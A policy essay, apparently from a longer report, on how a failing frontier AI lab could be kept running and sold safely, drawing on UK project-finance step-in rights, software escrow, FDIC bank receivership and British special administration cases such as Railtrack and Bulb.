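| Part | What the lab would record | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The location of every copy, including backups, unfinished versions and copies that partners hold | Search the lab's storage for copies missing from the list |
| Keys | At least two people who can unlock each copy, and their deputies | Have the deputies replace the keys while the usual holders are away |
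| Services | Which ones must continue, for how long, and what each needs | Have outside engineers run one for a day |
| Training runs | Which to stop first, and how to restart them | Stop one and restart it from saved progress |
| Cash | $4.5 billion in reserve, enough for three months | Ask for the balance and a three-month forecast within a day |
| Successors | At least two organisations able to run and protect the models | Give one of them a mock sale file and ask what is missing |

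A list of the copies of the weights and the people who hold the keys would be very useful to a thief. Banks divide their plans into public and confidential sections. A lab should go further and store the list of copies separately from the list of key holders. An outside custodian could hold spare keys in escrow.

The lab could decide which services must continue by borrowing a method from British public procurement. The UK Government's *Resolution planning guidance note* (2021) describes a tool that sorts contracts into gold, silver and bronze based on the harm a failure would cause, how easily the customer could switch supplier and the contract's value. Software that hospital staff rely on might be gold and run for the full three months, with further support after a sale. A tool for making birthday cards might be bronze and close after 30 days' notice. Agents in the middle of a task would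 need time to finish it or reach a safe stopping point.

If stopping training cut the lab's spending by $500 million a month, the $4.5 billion reserve would last four and a half months instead of three. But a buyer might pay less for a lab whose models were falling behind. The lab would save $1.5 billion over a three-month sale, so its creditors would lose out if the sale price fell by more than that, or about 7%. The lab should first stop any run that builds on its unsafe model, whatever a buyer might pay for it, and then the runs that would add least to the sale price.

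The reserve would also trigger the handover of control, provided that someone could take over almost immediately. It would pay for an orderly sale, but guarding or destroying the weights after the lab closed would need a separate clean-up fund.

Choosing successors in advance gives a regulator time to check their security and finances. The lab should also decide, while it is solvent, whether any of them may receive the unreleased model. A bankruptcy judge could still disregard that decision and consider a bidder offering $2 billion more, unless a contract or statute prevented it.

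A regulator should test the plan with an exercise, ideally with little warning. The FDIC intends to test how quickly banks can load information for bidders into its online data room, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC updates IDI resolution planning for large banks* (2026). At the example lab, an outside team could arrive on a Friday and have until Monday to take control of every copy of the weights and keep the gold services running. The chief executive and the usual key holders would be out of reach. Any test that involved moving weights could use a dummy file of the same size, so that the exercise didn't create a chance to steal the real ones.

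For part of the weekend, the team should turn off internal access to the lab's own models to see whether engineers can maintain the lab's systems without them. If the lab failed the exercise, the regulator could bar it from starting larger training runs until it passed, much as Wells Fargo could not expand until it had fixed its plan.

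## Step-in rights in contracts and licences

A resolution plan is of little use unless someone has the right to carry it out, and a step-in right specifies in advance who that is. The most detailed step-in rights come from project finance, in which lenders fund a single project, such as a hospital, and rely on its income for repayment.

### How lenders take over a failing project

British governments bought many hospitals, schools and prisons through the Private Finance Initiative (PFI) and its successor, PF2. For a hospital, for example, a public body (the "authority") hires a company created for the project. The company borrows most of the money, builds the hospital and maintains it for decades in return for regular payments. Its lenders usually can't sell the hospital if the company defaults, so they rely on those payments as security. Because the payments stop if the authority ends the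 contract, the lenders sign a "direct agreement" with the authority and the company that gives them a chance to rescue the project before that happens.

Under the draft standard terms in HM Treasury's *Standardisation of PF2 Contracts* (2012), the process starts with a default notice. Before ending the contract because of the company's failings, the authority must give the lenders its reasons in writing. The draft suggests at least 120 days' notice during construction and 90 days once the building is in use. Within the first 30 days, the authority must also tell the lenders what the company owes it and which other obligations the company has not met. The authority cannot end the contract during the notice period, while the lenders decide whether the project is worth saving.

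If the lenders go ahead, they give five days' notice and appoint a representative, such as a receiver, one of the lenders or another firm that the authority approves. The representative shares the company's rights under the contract, and the authority stops dealing with the company. The authority can't end the contract over earlier failings in running the building as long as the representative or the company is making all reasonable efforts to fix them, but it can still end the contract over a serious new breach. Penalty points from before the step-in don't count towards termination during this period, because lenders would be unlikely to take over a project that was one point away from losing its contract.

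The lenders can step out on 30 days' notice, after which the old penalty points count again, or they can transfer the contract permanently to a new contractor. The authority has 30 days to check that the new contractor has the legal powers, skilled staff and money to do the work, and it cannot unreasonably refuse the transfer.

| Stage | Who is liable to the authority |
|---|---|
| Notice and standstill | The project company |
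| Appointment of a representative | The company, but the authority can end the contract unless the lenders pay the debts it has listed as due |
| Step-in period | The company; the lenders have no direct liability but may lose money if a new breach ends the contract |
| Step-out | The company alone |
| Permanent transfer | The new contractor, for obligations from that date |

On some early projects, lenders had to accept a limited liability to step in. HM Treasury dropped this requirement because even a capped liability could deter them from doing so. The authority gives up little, since it can still end the contract if things get worse and would then pay less compensation.

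This timetable would be far too slow for an AI lab. If the example lab's lenders took 90 days to decide, the lab would use up its reserve before anyone took over. Lenders to a lab would need to decide within days, so they would have to do most of their checks in advance.

### The public client's own right

The authority has a separate right to step in when it needs to solve a serious problem quickly. It can do so in an emergency, if there is a serious risk to people, property or the environment, or if it has a legal duty to act. It must tell the company in writing what it will do, why, when it will start and how long it expects to take. While the authority is stepping in, the company doesn't have to provide the affected services, but it must help the authority.

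The standard terms allow the authority to step in even if the company has done nothing wrong, but they never oblige it to do so. If the company is not at fault, the authority pays the normal fee and bears the cost of the intervention. If the company has broken the contract, the authority deducts its costs from the fee.

British government contracts still contain similar clauses. A January 2026 Home Office contract, *The Private Sector Partner (PSP) for the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE)*, lets the department take control of particular services or bring in another firm to help. The supplier, PA Consulting, must submit a plan for resuming work at least 20 working days before the department hands the services back, and the department must be satisfied that the supplier is ready. A similar condition would suit a lab that had lost control of its weights, because the lab would have to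 show it had fixed the weakness before it got its systems back.

Public bodies often have trouble using their rights when a project company collapses. A hospital might want to keep the company's maintenance contractors, but the lenders have first claim on those contracts too. NISTA's *Navigating the risks of PFI project distress* (2024), guidance from Britain's infrastructure authority, gives an example in which the public body has 15 days to decide after the lenders have had 90. If it takes over a contract, it also takes on whatever the company owes that contractor. By then the contractors may be unpaid because the lenders have taken the project's cash. The public body could pay them directly, but it might not recover the money if the main contract ended.

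### Operators and suppliers of last resort

The law can also provide a replacement operator without relying on each customer's contract. Under the Railways Act 1993, the British government must keep passenger trains running if a private operator's franchise ends and nobody replaces it. It has had to do this twice on the East Coast main line between London and Edinburgh. National Express lost the franchise in 2009, after the recession left the line earning too little to cover the payments the company had promised the government. A state-owned company ran the trains until Stagecoach and Virgin took over in 2015. They had also promised too much, and in June 2018 the line returned to public control as London North Eastern Railway.

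Trains kept running both times, largely because the private operators owned little. Network Rail owned the track and leasing companies owned most of the trains, so the government's company could take over the staff and the leases without buying the track or the trains. A lab may similarly rent its computers, but it owns its weights and much of the software that runs them.

Energy suppliers in Great Britain need a licence, and when one fails, the regulator, Ofgem, can appoint another as "supplier of last resort" to take on its customers but not the company itself. Wholesale gas prices rose nearly sixfold during 2021, and 29 suppliers failed between July 2021 and May 2022. The National Audit Office's *The energy supplier market* (2022) found that Ofgem moved nearly 2.4 million customers of 28 of these companies to ten other suppliers. The other company, Bulb Energy, went into special administration.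 Almost nobody lost power, though some households with prepayment meters (fewer than 100) reported being cut off before their new supplier took over.

The National Audit Office put the cost at about £2.7 billion, which is £94 for each customer in the country, or more than £1,100 for each customer who moved. Onboarding and other administration accounted for only £44 million. About £2 billion covered the gap between the market price of energy and the capped price that the new suppliers could charge. The rest went mainly on refunding customers' credit balances, financing costs and payments that the failed companies had missed for renewable energy.

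The new suppliers recover their costs through a levy on household bills. They normally wait about 15 months for the first payment, but Ofgem shortened the wait because so many companies had failed at once. By May 2022 it had approved £1.8 billion of claims and expected another £548 million. Utility Week's *Ofgem provisionally approves £426m of SoLR levy claims* later reported that the second round was somewhat smaller than expected.

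Some of this cost arose because the failed companies' customers moved to new suppliers without the companies' assets. If a failed supplier had contracts to buy energy at earlier, lower prices, its administrator could sell them to repay creditors, and perhaps shareholders, while the new supplier bought energy at the current price and passed the cost on to the public. Similarly, if another company took on the example lab's customers but a trustee sold the lab's cheapest computing contracts to the highest bidder, the new provider would have to rent chips at the current price. A step-in clause should therefore transfer the computing contracts along with the customers.

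### Software escrow

Companies that buy software often receive a working program without its source code, the instructions that programmers need to repair or change it. Under an escrow agreement, the supplier deposits the source code and related materials with an independent agent, who releases them to the customer if, for example, the supplier becomes insolvent or stops maintaining the software. The Cabinet Office's *Model Services Contract Guidance* (2025) suggests considering escrow for custom software that the supplier will still own, but not for standard products such as Microsoft Word.

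A deposit may be useless because it is out of date, lacks a component or comes without instructions for building the program. The guidance therefore recommends that each agreement specify how often the supplier must update the deposit, how thoroughly the agent must check it and who pays. A basic check might confirm only that the files open. In a much better check, engineers build the program from the deposit alone and run it. There appear to be no independent figures on how often deposits are unusable. Escrow agents say many are incomplete, but they have a financial interest in saying so because they sell the checks.

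### Who could step into an AI lab

A cloud company is the most obvious operator, since it owns the computers and may already have the weights on them. Some cloud companies also sell access to other labs' models, so they have engineers who know how to run them. But a cloud company can be a lab's creditor, shareholder and competitor at once. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells its own Gemini models. A company in that position might gain from declaring a default early.

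Lenders have money and a reason to act quickly. In a PFI project, their interests largely match the public's, because the authority pays less if the hospital is badly run. A lab's lenders would care mostly about its sale price, and they might want to release the model that the example lab considers unsafe. Their agreement would have to forbid that release, and should also require any permanent replacement to be able to protect the weights.

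A government department could step in to protect its own service, but it would probably lack the engineers, and its contract would not protect other customers. A trust with no financial stake in the lab could make a more impartial decision, but it would have no engineers or computers. It makes sense for the trust to decide when to step in, a cloud company to run the models on the trust's instructions, and the lab's reserve to pay. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could not do this with its power to elect directors alone, and would need a contract with the company that runs the computers.

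### Why a copy of the weights is not enough

If the operator received only the example lab's weights, it would still need the software that spreads the model across many chips and handles customers' requests, as well as enough chips to run it. It would need the lab's account records to identify customers, and control of the web addresses that customers' programs contact to receive their requests. Agents in the middle of a task would need their saved work and permission to keep using their customers' accounts. The operator would also need the filters that block dangerous requests and some of the staff who maintain them.

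A thief could manage with much less. A model with two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up two terabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte, which fits on a portable drive. With no customers to serve, a thief might need only a few powerful servers, and would not need the filters. A competent engineer could probably write any missing software. Sending a copy of the weights to an escrow agent therefore creates another target for thieves without providing a working backup.

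The lab could reduce the risk by encrypting the deposit and dividing the key among five people so that any three could unlock it. If each had a 5% chance of losing their part to a thief, and those risks were independent, the chance of a thief getting three parts would be about 0.1%. The real risk would be higher, because someone who could hack or bribe one keyholder might do the same to others. The encryption would also stop protecting the weights once the operator unlocked them.

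It would be safer to leave the weights on the computers that already run them, and to put the software, account records and access keys in escrow. The operator could then take control without anyone making another copy of the weights. This arrangement would not help if those computers failed or their owner refused to cooperate, so the lab would still need a well-guarded backup. The unsafe model should stay out of the arrangement, since no customer depends on it.

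### Where step-in rights fail

A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so a hospital's agreement with the example lab would not oblige the cloud company to keep the computers on. PFI projects deal with this through separate direct agreements with important subcontractors, and a lab would need the same with its cloud companies. Thousands of customers could not all take control at once, so one trustee would have to act for them, much as one agent does for a group of lenders.

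Taking over those contracts could be expensive. If $3 billion of the example lab's debt were unpaid cloud bills, whoever stepped into the cloud contract might have to pay that amount before serving any customers. The agreement with the cloud company should limit what a newcomer has to pay, ideally to the cost of computing from the day it takes over.

Bankruptcy could block the step-in. In the United States, the automatic stay would probably apply to it, and courts generally won't enforce a clause that strips a company of its contractual rights because it has gone bankrupt. Governments can still enforce public safety laws during a stay, but a department relying on its own supply contract would probably count as an ordinary customer. In Britain, the Home Office's agreement with PA Consulting accepts that insolvency laws may restrict what each side can enforce.

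Escrow agreements are somewhat better protected. Under section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, a customer with a licence to use a bankrupt company's software can generally keep its rights, including those under a related escrow agreement, if it continues to pay royalties. But most of an AI lab's customers buy access to a service and have no licence to run the model themselves, so this rule might not help them.

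A step-in clause could take effect before bankruptcy, for instance when the example lab's cash fell to $4.5 billion. But the lab's managers might file for bankruptcy at $4.6 billion to keep control. Even if the operator took over the systems first, a court might order it to return them if the lab later filed for bankruptcy.

Ofgem largely avoids this conflict because it uses its licensing system to move customers to a new supplier and leaves the failed company's property to its creditors. Congress could create a similar system for AI, but switching models is harder than switching electricity suppliers. A household gets the same electricity from its new supplier, whereas a hospital that had to switch to another lab's model overnight would need to retest its software before relying on it.

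## Receivership: how failed banks are taken over in a weekend

Bank regulators can take control of a failing bank without a contract. When an American bank fails, the agency that chartered it closes it and appoints a receiver, usually the FDIC, which immediately takes over the powers of the bank's managers and shareholders. Zhang counts 3,520 bank failures since the FDIC was created in 1933, and only five years without one. Before then, winding up a bank took about six years and depositors got back only part of their money, so they had good reason to empty their accounts at the first rumour of trouble. Now the FDIC can close a bank on a Friday evening and have it running again on Monday morning.

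### Finding a buyer in secret

The work starts well before the Friday closing. If a bank is running out of capital, preparing and selling it generally takes up to 90 days, according to the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook*. FDIC staff visit the bank to collect records of its deposits, loans, contracts and computer systems, and ask its board to let bidders inspect it. Outside specialists value a sample of the loans, and the FDIC uses the results to estimate what the rest would sell for.

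The FDIC keeps the sale confidential, since news of it could start a run. It picks possible bidders by size, capital, ratings and location, and asks their regulators to approve them. Under the Texas Department of Banking's *Bidding on a Failing Bank*, for example, a bidder generally needs one of the top two ratings for its management and overall condition, ample capital and no enforcement action against it. The failing bank must also be a reasonable size for the bidder to absorb. Approved bidders sign a confidentiality agreement and then see the same records in an online data room. Meanwhile, the bank can keep trying to save itself, and the FDIC calls off the sale if it raises enough money.

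Sealed bids are due one or two weeks before the closure if time allows. The FDIC must choose the option, including liquidation, that costs its insurance fund least. Suppose a bank has $900 million of insured deposits, $100 million of uninsured deposits and assets that would sell for $800 million. In a liquidation, depositors as a group would recover 80 cents on the dollar. The FDIC pays insured depositors in full and takes over their claims, so it would lose $180 million, and the uninsured depositors would lose $20 million. If a buyer offered to take all the deposits and assets in return for $150 million from the FDIC, the FDIC would save $30 million and the uninsured depositors would lose nothing. If the only buyer wanted $190 million, the FDIC would have to refuse, and the uninsured depositors would lose $20 million.

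### From Friday to Monday

The buyer signs the contract before the bank closes. On Friday evening, once the FDIC becomes receiver, its staff take custody of the building, records and loans, post notices at the bank and online, and notify other banks that dealt with the failed bank. Over the weekend they work with the bank's own employees to enter any unrecorded transactions and make the accounts balance. They split the balance sheet into what the buyer is taking and what stays with the receiver. On Monday the depositors are customers of the buyer. The buyer and the FDIC normally have up to 364 days to correct mistakes in the figures.

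Closing a bank after the markets shut on a Friday leaves fewer transactions half finished. In June 1974, German regulators instead closed Herstatt Bank, a fairly small bank with a large currency business, in the middle of the working day. Zhang recounts that Herstatt had already received currency it had bought but had not yet paid for it, because American markets had not opened. Banks in New York and elsewhere then held back payments until they could be sure of being paid themselves.

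An AI lab has no quiet period like a bank's weekend. Its customers' software and agents run at night and at weekends, so at any hour some will be partway through a task. A receiver would have to take control of the lab while its models kept running.

### Bridge banks and contracts

About 71% of failures have ended with another bank taking over the deposits and some or all of the assets. Buyers can be nervous about doubtful loans, so the FDIC sometimes agrees to share future losses on them. In the crisis that began in 2007, buyers bore as little as 20% of the losses on covered loans. If no bid is cheaper than liquidation, the FDIC pays insured depositors directly, usually by the next business day, up to $250,000 for each depositor and type of account.

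If a large bank is worth keeping whole but would take longer than a weekend to sell, the FDIC can set up a bridge bank, a temporary national bank that takes over the deposits and whichever assets the FDIC chooses. The FDIC replaces the board and removes any executives who contributed to the failure. A bridge bank can operate for two years, with up to three one-year extensions. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, reports that since April 2025 the FDIC has focused its planning for large banks on selling the bank over a weekend or running it briefly while looking for a buyer.

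The receiver also has unusual power over contracts. It can cancel burdensome ones, generally within 180 days, and the other party can claim only its direct losses, not lost profits. It can also enforce a contract despite a clause that ends it because the bank has failed, and for 90 days the other party generally cannot terminate even if the bank has missed payments. Special rules apply to derivatives and similar financial contracts. Courts cannot stop the receiver's work by injunction, but a creditor whose claim the FDIC rejects can sue afterwards.

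These powers would work well for an AI lab in receivership. A cloud company that lost a ten-year contract could not claim the profit it had expected from the remaining years, which would leave more for other creditors. The 90-day bar on termination would cover almost all of the three months that the example lab needs for a sale. The receiver would presumably still have to pay for the computing power it used in that time.

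### Orderly liquidation of larger companies

The FDIC's ordinary powers cover only insured banks, which excludes Lehman Brothers and the parent companies of the largest American banks. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act therefore created the orderly liquidation authority, which lets the FDIC take over a financial company whose bankruptcy would seriously harm US financial stability. Nobody has used it yet, but the FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) explains how it would work.

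Three parties must agree to a takeover, in what officials call the "three keys" process. Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend it, and the Treasury Secretary must then approve it after consulting the president. The Securities and Exchange Commission replaces the FDIC if the company is mainly a securities broker, and the director of the Federal Insurance Office does so if it is an insurer. The Secretary must find, among other things, that the company is in default or close to it, that no private rescue is available and that a takeover would reduce the harm.

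If the company's directors consent, the FDIC becomes receiver straight away. If they object, the Treasury must petition the federal district court in Washington, which has 24 hours to decide. The court can review only whether the Secretary was "arbitrary and capricious" in finding that the company was failing and that it was a financial company. It cannot consider whether bankruptcy would have been better. The takeover goes ahead unless the court rules against the Treasury in time. A court that does so must give its reasons immediately, and the Treasury can then correct the petition and refile it. An AI lab would fall outside this law, however much damage its collapse might do, because it is not a financial company.

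For a large banking group, the FDIC expects to put only the parent company into receivership. The subsidiaries, including the banks, would keep operating under a bridge company. The claims of the parent's shareholders and most of its unsecured creditors would remain with the failed parent and absorb the losses, so the bridge company would start with substantial assets and much less debt. Managers chosen from the FDIC's list of vetted candidates would run it day to day, while the FDIC would control major decisions such as selling a division. Creditors would exchange their claims for securities in the restructured business, probably after nine months or more.

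The bridge company would need cash in the meantime, and private lenders might hesitate. The FDIC can borrow for it from the Treasury's Orderly Liquidation Fund, at first up to 10% of the failed company's total assets. To borrow more, or to keep the money for more than 30 days, the FDIC needs the Treasury to approve a repayment plan. The limit then becomes 90% of the fair value of the assets available to repay the loan. The interest rate includes a surcharge to encourage early repayment. The fund is not meant to absorb losses, so if the failed company's assets do not cover the loan, the FDIC must collect the rest from other financial companies.

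### Protecting creditors from a bad rescue

A receiver who moves this fast, with so little supervision by courts, could easily treat some creditors unfairly. The usual safeguard is that no creditor may end up worse off than in an ordinary liquidation. In the European Union, an independent valuer estimates afterwards what each creditor would have received, and a fund financed by banks makes up any shortfall. Title II sets a similar minimum, based on a Chapter 7 liquidation. For ordinary bank failures, American law also makes the liquidation value the most the receiver can owe a creditor, so creditors have no right to share in any extra value a rescue preserves.

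Suppose Congress passed a similar law for AI labs, and a receiver took over the example lab on the day its cash ran out. A public fund could lend the $4.5 billion needed to run the lab for three months and would be repaid from the sale.

| | Broken up, no cash left | Sold whole, no cash left | Sold whole, taken over three months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale proceeds | $12bn | $22bn | $22bn |
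| Repaid to the public fund | Nothing | $4.5bn | Nothing |
| To secured creditors | $10bn | $10bn | $10bn |
| Left for unsecured creditors | $2bn | $7.5bn | $12bn |
| Share of unsecured debt paid | 10% | 37.5% | 60% |

In the last column, the lab pays for the three months with its own remaining $4.5 billion. Public funding saves more than half the value that a late takeover would otherwise destroy, but taking over earlier is better and puts no public money at risk.

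The size of the loan would depend on how the fund valued the lab. Under Title II's first limit, a lab with $22 billion of assets could borrow $2.2 billion, enough for about six weeks. The second limit would be $10.8 billion if the fund valued the lab as a working business and left out the $10 billion of assets pledged to secured creditors. If it used the break-up value, the limit would be only $1.8 billion, and this cautious valuation could itself cause a break-up, because the lab would have to close after about five weeks.

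The lab might also sell for less than expected. If it sold for less than $16.5 billion, the unsecured creditors would recover less than in a break-up and could demand compensation. Below $14.5 billion, the public fund would lose money too. Title II would pass that loss on to other financial companies. A levy on AI labs would draw on only a few large companies, which the same events might have weakened.

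If a bidder would pay $2 billion for the lab's unsafe model in a break-up, the safeguard would entitle the unsecured creditors to 20% instead of 10%. A receiver who broke up the lab and deleted the model might then owe them $2 billion. A law could prevent this by giving no value to a model that nobody may lawfully buy. If the receiver sold the whole lab without the model, creditors would get 37.5% and so would have no claim for compensation.

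### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Silicon Valley Bank had about $200 billion in assets, and more than 90% of its deposits were uninsured. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 it announced that it needed to raise funds to cover billions of dollars in losses, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. California's banking regulator closed the bank that Friday and appointed as receiver the FDIC, which had had two days to prepare instead of 90.

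By Sunday evening, the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury had agreed to protect every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. The least-cost rule allows an exception when a failure threatens the whole financial system, and they invoked it. The Federal Reserve also offered one-year loans to any eligible bank with suitable collateral. The FDIC moved Silicon Valley Bank's deposits to a bridge bank and announced on 26 March that First Citizens Bank would buy the bridge bank. The FDIC estimated at the time that this would cost the insurance fund about $20 billion. According to Zhang, the fund pays out $1 billion or less in most years.

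The panic spread to Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank already weakened by years of scandals. A year earlier, Switzerland's financial regulator had called the bank's emergency plan "effective and ready to implement". On 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by its larger rival, UBS, instead of using this plan. The central bank provided $108 billion of support, and the government agreed to cover about $10 billion of possible losses. The authorities also wiped out $17 billion of Credit Suisse's bonds while its shareholders still received something, although shareholders normally take losses before bondholders. Shareholders got no vote on the deal, and the authorities waived competition law. The merged bank's balance sheet was about twice the size of the Swiss economy.

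### Whether regulators would use an untested power

Zhang thinks these events expose two flaws in the American system. One is that taking over a single company does not calm a panic about all of them. In Zhang's account, the panics of 1933, 2008 and 2023 eased only after governments offered support across the system, such as deposit insurance or emergency loans open to many institutions.

The other flaw is that officials facing a panic will probably prefer a bailout that has worked before to a procedure that nobody has tried, because a mistake could cause a recession. At the start of a panic, they cannot tell whether one bank has made unusual mistakes or many banks share the problem. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, was unusually exposed, but rising interest rates had hurt every bank that held long-term bonds. Wealthy depositors and investors were also publicly demanding a rescue.

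Orderly liquidation could still work for an isolated failure. Zhang, in *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation*, cites Continental Illinois, a bank rescued in 1984, and Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. Zhang proposes practising on companies large enough to matter but small enough for a mistake to be bearable. Congress would lower the size threshold for the Dodd-Frank regime from $250 billion in assets to perhaps $25 billion, which would cover at least 85 bank holding companies. Zhang points out that the Federal Reserve took nine months to set up six emergency lending programmes in the 2008 crisis, but only two months to set up 13 during the COVID-19 pandemic, because it had experience by then.

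The best reply to Zhang's article is that Silicon Valley Bank was a poor test of Title II. Two years before the article appeared, the FDIC had explained that Title II excludes insured banks and that ordinary receivership suits large regional banks better, since nearly all their business is inside the bank. Officials did use receivership and a bridge bank in 2023, but they abandoned the plan to make uninsured depositors bear losses. The remedy is also incomplete, because the $250 billion threshold determines which companies write resolution plans. Title II has no minimum size, but it requires a threat to financial stability, which the failure of a $25 billion company would rarely pose. Congress would have to relax that condition as well before officials could get any practice.

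Credit Suisse is stronger evidence for Zhang's view. The trouble was largely confined to one bank and the resolution plan was ready, but the authorities still chose a merger. They worried about the effects of imposing losses on bondholders and about whether customers would trust a restructured bank. Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, acknowledged in a speech reported by ABA Banking Journal (2024) that until the agency had successfully resolved one of the largest US banks, there would "be questions as to whether it can be done". So Zhang is probably right about how officials behave, although the American evidence is weaker than it first appears.

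### What a lab would lack

Bank receivership depends heavily on deposit insurance. Because most depositors know their money is safe, they leave it where it is, and there is still a business to sell on Monday. An AI lab's customers have no such guarantee and could start moving to a rival as soon as they heard of trouble. This would be slower than a bank run because the lab would lose future revenue rather than existing cash, but each departure would lower the sale price. A public promise to keep the service running for three months, with money set aside to honour it, could persuade many customers to wait.

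Frontier labs also have no equivalent of the FDIC. A new agency that dealt only with them might wait years for its first case and lose its best people. It would make more sense to give the job to an existing body with other work and keep outside engineers on standby contracts, much as the FDIC does with financial advisers and recruiters.

There also appears to be no case of a receiver taking over a frontier lab, so the first attempt could involve one of the most important companies in the industry, with no past failures to learn from. Zhang's remedy is more useful here than in banking. A receiver could start with smaller AI companies, whose customers would notice a failure but could survive a clumsy sale, and learn how to secure model weights and keep a service running.

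Cloud companies and rival labs have the money and skills to run a large model, so they could be buyers. But there are only a few of them, while America has thousands of banks. Even the FDIC finds large banks hard to sell. Its chairman, Travis Hill, has called its criteria for bidders "too restrictive when it comes to large failures", according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC posts sample docs to provide clarity into marketing, sale process* (2025). Even if a regulator had approved a lab's successors in advance, selling it to the strongest rival might create a company that no government would dare let fail, as happened in Switzerland.

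A lab could make a takeover easier by copying the way large banks organise themselves. If the parent company owed the debts and a subsidiary held the weights, staff and computing contracts, a receiver could take over the parent while the subsidiary carried on. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve recommend that the largest banks give subsidiaries providing critical services enough resources to operate for six months without the parent's help. The example lab would need $9 billion for this, which is all its cash, so it would have had to set this up earlier, when it had more.

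None of this would be enough if a lab failed because investors had lost faith in the whole industry. Its rivals would be short of money too, so the receiver might find no buyer willing to pay more than the break-up value. The government would then have to choose, as bank regulators did in 2023, between letting several institutions close at once and lending to all those that seemed sound, which might keep some open that ought to shut.

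## Special administration: keeping an essential service running

A bank receiver can do the most urgent work in a weekend because depositors mainly need access to their money. Customers of a water company or a railway need the company to keep running, perhaps for months, until somebody repairs its finances or buys it. Britain has special insolvency rules for such companies. The rules for water companies date from soon after the industry's privatisation in 1989, according to the Institute of Directors' *Policy Explainer Special Administration Regimes*.

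### How it differs from ordinary administration

In an ordinary British administration, an insolvency practitioner takes over from the directors and tries to rescue the company or, failing that, to get its creditors more than they would receive if it closed. The administrator has no separate duty to the company's customers. *A critical review of UK Special Administrations and their alternatives* (2026) argues that ordinary insolvency law therefore protects critical services poorly. The table compares ordinary administration with the rules for energy suppliers, which the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023) describes in detail.

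| | Ordinary administration | Special administration of an energy supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | The company, its directors or a creditor | The minister, or Ofgem with the minister's consent, if the High Court agrees |
| First aim | Rescue the company, or get creditors more than a closure would | Keep customers supplied at the lowest reasonably practicable cost |
| Other insolvency steps | Mostly blocked once it begins | Creditors must warn the government before they start one, so that it can apply for special administration instead |
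| Money | The company's own funds and any new loans | Government loans, with any shortfall recoverable from the industry |
| Ways out | Rescue, sale or closure | Rescue, or transfer of the business to another company |

PwC's *Special administration regime* notes that in some industries only the minister can seek special administration, but for a water company the regulator, Ofwat, can seek it too. Until 2024 a water company's administrator could only transfer the business to a new owner, after which the old company went into liquidation. Greenberg Traurig's *Changes to the Special Administration Regime for UK Water Companies* explains that the administrator can now also try to rescue the company, or move its assets into a new subsidiary that is easier to sell.

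A statutory transfer scheme can move licences, contracts and debts to the new owner together, even if a contract would normally require the other party's consent. This would help the buyer of an AI lab whose software and data licences might not otherwise transfer.

Britain now has 21 of these regimes outside finance, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), which calls them fragmented, outdated and inconsistently applied. They cover sectors including energy networks, railways, air traffic control, postal services, social housing and further education colleges. Harper James' *Special administration* also lists "licensee nuclear companies". Parliament added these in 2022, but older reactors have no such regime because the law covers only new projects that customers help pay for through their bills during construction, such as the Sizewell C power station.

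### Railtrack

Railtrack owned Britain's railway tracks, signals and main stations. In October 2000 a broken rail derailed a train at Hatfield, north of London, killing four people. Railtrack imposed speed limits across the country while it looked for cracks in other rails, and the repairs and compensation to train operators used up its cash. A year later it needed more public money, but the transport secretary, Stephen Byers, refused and obtained a High Court order on 7 October 2001 that put the company into railway administration.

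Trains kept running, but the administration lasted almost a year. It ended in October 2002, when Network Rail, a new company with no shareholders, bought Railtrack for £500 million and took on its debts of about £7 billion. The government had first insisted that taxpayers would not compensate shareholders, but it contributed £300 million to speed up the deal. It had also lent the administrators money to run the network. Shareholders in Railtrack's parent company, which had stayed out of administration, eventually received about £2.50 a share. The shares had cost £3.80 at privatisation in 1996 and stood at £2.80 when trading stopped.

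Almost 50,000 small shareholders in Railtrack sued, claiming that Byers had deliberately pushed the company into insolvency to get it cheaply. They lost in the High Court in 2005, but they had some reason to be suspicious. Tom Winsor, the rail regulator, could have increased Railtrack's income, and he said that ministers had threatened emergency legislation to prevent this. When a company relies on public money, a government that wants to take it over can help to make it insolvent. If an AI lab lived mainly on government contracts, a court should examine its finances independently of the minister who wanted control.

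### Bulb Energy

Bulb supplied gas and electricity to about 1.5 million households and failed in November 2021 as wholesale prices soared. Ofgem was moving other failed suppliers' customers to different companies, but officials doubted that the market could absorb more than a million households at once. A government letter published by the UK Parliament also mentions the fear that Bulb's failure would cause problems for the rest of the industry.

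Officials expected special administration to cost the public £1 billion in the end, compared with up to £1.3 billion for the alternatives. It would need more money at first, but Bulb could keep its contracts to buy energy at earlier, lower prices. The High Court appointed three administrators from the advisory firm Teneo, who answered to the court and ran the company day to day. The government provided loans and kept control of some major decisions.

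The most important of these was how to buy energy. The government told Teneo to buy it one day ahead instead of fixing prices months ahead, while Ofgem advised fixing at least some prices. Teneo later estimated that buying day by day had saved £240.7 million, but taxpayers would have paid the difference if daily prices had turned out higher than the fixed ones. Officials had spent years preparing for the failure of a large supplier, but according to the National Audit Office, the handbook they wrote for it contained no policy on buying energy.

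Finding a buyer took most of 2022. Advisers contacted 77 companies and investors, and only Octopus Energy, a rival supplier, made a final bid. It paid £113 million for Bulb's customers in December 2022, 13 months after the administration began. The government provided £1.22 billion to complete the transfer, mostly as a loan, and bought the customers' energy until the end of March. Three other suppliers challenged the sale in court and lost, as Mills & Reeve's *Court upholds sale of Bulb to Octopus Energy* reports.

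| Date | Estimated public cost |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | £6.49 billion before repayments, the official forecast at its peak |
| January 2023 | £3.02 billion before repayments, or about £0.25 billion after them |
| June 2024 | About £6 million still to recover |

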